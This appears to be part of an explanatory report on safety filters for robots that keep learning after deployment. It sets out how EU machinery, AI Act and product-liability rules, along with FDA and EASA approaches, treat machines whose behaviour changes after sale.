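Suppose a robot's joint must not turn faster than 2 radians per second. Then h = 2 − speed, and if λ = 10 per second, the rule allows an acceleration of at most 10 × (2 − speed).

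| Joint speed | Highest acceleration allowed | Learner asks for | Filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2.1 | −1 | 5 | −1 |

A real robot has many limits, including joint angles, motor forces and distances between its limbs. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, built a filter that searches for the command that satisfies all these limits while staying as close as possible to the policy's own. They tested it on a real Unitree H1 humanoid whose policy had already learned to avoid breaking its limits. The filter cut violations by 92%, from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. On a real seven-joint robotic arm, it eliminated them.

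The humanoid had no violations in simulation, where the filter's model of the robot was almost exact. On the real robot, the filter has to estimate outside forces, such as the impact of a foot on the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues proved that if errors in these estimates change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. In the example above, an error of 1 radian per second squared would allow a speed of up to 2.1 radians per second. The results show that the filter works on hardware, but because the policies did not learn during the tests, they don't show how it affects a robot that keeps learning.

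Other filters predict collisions before they happen. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot's next five footsteps and searches for better ones if it predicts a collision. A real Unitree Go2 using this filter completed all its runs among obstacles. However, the filter needs the position of every obstacle and can't guarantee that the robot will avoid them. In simulation, most of the remaining collisions came from legs swinging between safe footholds. Doubling the search rounds from three to six increased collisions, because the robot had already moved by the time the plan was ready.

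In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a real wheeled robot completed all ten obstacle courses with a learned filter, while the best planner without one completed seven. Ten courses are too few to establish a low failure rate.

### Learning behind a filter

A filter can interfere with learning. Suppose the learner proposes an action of 5, 7 or 9, and the filter replaces each with a safe action of 1. The outcome is the same every time, so the learner can't tell which proposal was worst.

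Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the two actions instead, giving the safe action more weight as the danger grows. With a weight of 0.75 on the safe action, the proposals become 2, 2.5 and 3. The learner can still compare them, and its random exploration shrinks to a quarter. They used the method to train a real pole-balancing cart, a much simpler machine than a legged robot.

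In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) use the safe controller to teach the learner. The safe controller takes over before the robot reaches a safety limit, to allow for delays, and the learner trains on its actions until the robot is well within the limits again. They tested this on a simulated Go2. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) reports a similar method on a real robot. It shows results for four of 20 episodes, and the robot stayed within its limits in all four.

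The safe controller sometimes has to learn too, and the robot can fall while it does. *SafeExplorer* (2026) counts these earlier falls. With them included, the method reduced falls during learning on the four-legged Go1 by a factor of only 2.8. If 40 training runs shared one recovery controller, the factor would rise to 18.

If the safe controller is weak, the filter can also override the learner's every action. In one experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the filter kept a simulated hopping robot perfectly safe by intervening at every step.

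### What a filter cannot catch

A filter relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Cai and colleagues point out that a fixed safe controller can fail on ground it was not designed for, such as ice, so theirs updates its model from the latest sensor readings. Damage raises the same problem, because a controller that engineers verified as safe for a six-legged robot may not be safe once one of the legs stops working. The protection may therefore fail when the robot most needs to adapt.

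A filter that only rejects unsafe actions cannot help when no safe action exists, as when a robot is pushed so hard that it may fall whatever it does. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm. A simulated humanoid learned to give up its balance and fall away from a person. In a walking task, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. But the filter relies on a learned estimate of danger, not a proof, and the team's tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without measured failure rates.

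Filters also fail to prevent many safety violations by robots that follow written instructions. *CarryOn* (2026) reports that one policy for such robots broke safety limits in 52.6% of episodes on a tabletop benchmark even after safety training, which shows why a filter might help. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter cut collisions with moving hazards from 66% of episodes to 27%.

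Even a perfect filter enforces only the limits someone has written down. A robot can block a wheelchair user's path without touching anyone, or learn to spin its wheels on a wet ramp while every joint stays within its range. Bad advice from a language model is even harder to express as a number that reaches zero at the limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that shielding needs a formal description of the task, which general-purpose models usually lack.

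## What does the law require of machines that change after sale?

EU law allows a manufacturer to sell a machine that keeps learning, but the manufacturer has to foresee how the machine may change and keep the changes within safe limits, and is liable for the harm they cause. The main rules start to apply between December 2026 and August 2028.

| EU rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 |
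| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

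To see how the rules fit together, suppose a company sells a four-legged robot that carries boxes around warehouses. The robot adjusts its network's weights during use so that it can keep walking with a worn joint or an uneven load.

### Self-evolving behaviour

The main law for this robot is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can check most machines themselves, but for six categories they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Two of the six cover machine-learning systems that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers systems sold separately as safety components, and the other covers machines that have these systems built in.

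A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping when somebody comes close, and its failure could increase the risk. According to the preamble to the Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems need outside assessment because they depend on data, are hard to inspect, act autonomously and connect to other devices.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its preamble exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions, but it is unclear whether this covers a network that learned before sale and is now frozen. The testing company Intertek (2025) suggests that such a network may count as self-evolving, because it reads the rule as depending on a system's capabilities and not only on when the system learned, though this is not an official interpretation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation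 (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had published four chapters of its own guide by November 2026, but the drafting group had not fully approved the part on AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

The warehouse robot changes its own weights, so it is self-evolving on any reading. Whether the learning part ensures a safety function is harder to decide. Suppose a fixed sensor detects people and a fixed program orders the robot to stop. A wheeled robot could apply its brakes, but a legged robot has to take a few more steps to stop. If the learned policy controls those steps, it is arguably part of the safety function, and the company would need a notified body. The company might avoid this by having a fixed controller take over whenever the robot must stop.

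If the company does need a notified body, it can choose among three procedures. The body can examine a sample robot, and the company then ensures that the others match it. The body can instead approve and monitor the company's whole quality system, or check each robot. For a machine with a built-in learning system, the notified-body requirement covers only that system. Examining a sample works well for robots as they leave the factory, but after a month of learning they may no longer match the sample or each other.

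The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) record that a notified body is mandatory for all the categories in this part of the law. Industry groups asked for a delay of at least 24 months for the two learning categories in the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*. The Digital Omnibus did not include this delay, so the obligation starts on 20 January 2027.

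### What the robot may learn

The Machinery Regulation also sets safety requirements that apply whether or not a notified body is involved. Several of them concern learning:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
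- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- Software that ensures a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The ban on hazardous changes can apply even if the learner has no direct control over a safety function. Suppose the robot's sensor detects a person 1.5 metres away, and the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 1 metre per second it stops within 0.5 metres. If it learns a gait that takes it to 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres and hits the person, although the sensor works as before.

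The company could fix a maximum speed of 1.2 metres per second and let the robot learn freely below it. The robot would stop within 0.72 metres, or 1.44 metres if worn feet halved its deceleration. A limit outside the learner's control, like the safety filters described earlier, suits this rule better than many successful test runs, which cannot rule out a rare failure.

The requirement has an exception for objectives that the state of the art makes impossible to meet, but the manufacturer must still come as close as it can. A company that let its robot try new movements near people would struggle to use this exception, because it could have the robot practise away from them.

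Autonomous mobile machines must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk. Where relevant, a human supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must receive complete and accurate information about what the machine is doing, including warnings of danger. If the robot's weights were drifting slowly, a warning based only on visible mistakes might come too late.

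### The AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its product-safety duties to high-risk systems. AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs outside assessment under other EU law and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system might wrongly give low scores to applicants from one college. The employer would then hire few of them, so the system would get little evidence that it was wrong, and further training might strengthen the error. The earlier example of a robot that avoids stairs after one fall involves a similar loop.

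Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning either an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or a change in the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

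How useful this exception is depends on how precise the description must be. No provider can list the future weights of a network that learns from its users, and an assessor could not check a promise that the system "will improve with experience". A workable plan would probably describe what may change, the range within which performance must stay, and the tests that would detect a breach. The Article doesn't settle how wide that range may be.

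### How the Digital Omnibus changed the rules for machinery

Under the original AI Act, the company might have had to meet the high-risk requirements of both laws. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the relevant standards under the AI Act to show that they meet these requirements.

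The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also reflect Article 15, so its rule on feedback loops should apply to the warehouse robot. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so they need not include its exception for changes planned in advance, although the Machinery Regulation has a similar exception.

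EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French occupational-risk body, stresses that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own limits on learning will apply from January 2027, so at no point can the robot learn without legal limits.

The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI that only optimises performance without affecting safety, but still covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A gait learner would probably count if its failure could make a heavy robot fall on someone, even though it may seem only to improve performance.

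Even then, the robot's AI would be high-risk only if the robot needed outside assessment, which depends on whether its safety functions rely on learning. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learning out of those functions. That makes the functions easier to verify, but a robot whose sensor and emergency stop work perfectly can still fall on somebody.

Under the omnibus, EU countries may also allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery. The company could use such a test to observe how its robots learn in a real warehouse before it sells them.

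### When does learning create a new machine?

The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. A change qualifies only if it happens after sale, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again.

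| Change to the warehouse robot | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| It shortens its steps under a heavy load, as the manufacturer planned | Not a substantial modification |
| The warehouse owner installs software that doubles its speed, and now needs a fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened | Substantial modification, and the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| The robot teaches itself an unforeseen lunge that calls for the same fence | Unclear |

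In the last case, the robot has changed by digital means, but the law gives the new duties to the "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification. The warehouse owner only used the robot as intended, and a robot is not a legal person. More likely, the robot never met the requirements, because its design allowed hazardous changes. The manufacturer would then have to correct, withdraw or recall it and tell the authorities about the danger.

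The definition works well for a new program installed on a particular day, but less well for a gait that changes slightly every hour. If the robot's learning added 1% to the force of its steps each day, no single day's change would require a fence, but after 70 days the force would have doubled. An inspector would have to compare the robot with the version originally assessed, not the previous day's.

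The record-keeping rules may also miss changes that a machine makes to itself. The manufacturer must enable a log of each version of safety software "uploaded" after sale and keep it for five years, but a robot that changes its own weights does not upload anything. Another rule requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration, which could cover new weights, but the text does not mention them.

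Storing every version would be easy. The earlier fleet of 1,000 robots with daily updates would produce 1.8 million versions in five years. If each policy has 100,000 four-byte weights, the archive would take up about 730 gigabytes. Finding out which of those versions were safe would be difficult. Saved versions would also allow rollback, which is one way to meet the duty to keep the machine correctable.

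Under the AI Act's transitional rule, high-risk systems already on sale when the Act's requirements start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus extends this exemption to new units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A system that learns may keep its original learning rule while its weights and behaviour change a great deal, and the omnibus does not specify whether that counts as a change of design.

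### Liability for learned behaviour

The rules described so far aim to prevent accidents. The Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, sets out when a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

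A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the product is affected by any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

Suppose the warehouse robot learns a heavier step in its sixth month and breaks a worker's foot in its eighth. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, which it generally keeps while it can still send updates. So the company probably could not escape liability by arguing that the robot was safe when sold. The worker could claim for the injury, but the directive would not cover damage to the warehouse's shelves, because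 it excludes property used only for business.

The company might argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the robot. Some countries may exclude this defence. Where the defence is allowed, it depends on what science could have revealed, not on how many tests the company ran. Published experiments already show that learning systems can acquire harmful behaviour, which would weaken the argument.

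The worker could struggle to prove a defect in a learning machine, because the robot's weights may have changed again since the accident. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that a defect is likely. But the worker has three years to sue, while the Machinery Regulation requires the record of safety decisions to be kept for only one year. The record's sole purpose is to show the authorities that the machine complies, so it is also uncertain whether the worker could use it in a private claim.

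Liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. According to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can cause such a modification, and the new period then starts when the modification is "actually made". If a robot's gait changed gradually over two years, a court would have to decide which date counts as the start.

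### Medical devices and aircraft

The United States has a more developed system for planned changes to medical devices. Since a law of December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

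1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results an update must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, the maker of software that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it on data from new sensors. The plan could require every update to find at least 95% of irregular heartbeats in a fixed set of recordings. Under the plan, the maker could not release an update that found 94%.

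The FDA's guidance has the same basic idea as Article 43 of the AI Act but gives more practical detail. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use. It also allows automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. In principle, a device could adapt to one patient, but each change would still have to pass the tests in the plan, which suits a model that retrains once a month better than one that changes with every heartbeat.

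For the warehouse robot, a similar plan might allow changes in step length and timing but not in maximum speed or force. Each new gait would have to pass simulated tests before the robot used it near people. A robot that had just damaged a leg would have to wait for the test results or switch to a gait that had already passed.

European aviation is stricter. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers only models trained beforehand and frozen when the agency approves them. It excludes learning in flight, so it offers no route to approval for an adaptive network like the one NASA tested on its F-15.

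The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in more aviation rules. Those requirements include the rule on feedback loops, but taking it into account does not oblige EASA to approve aircraft that learn in flight. A manufacturer can still collect data during flights, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version as a change to the aircraft's design.
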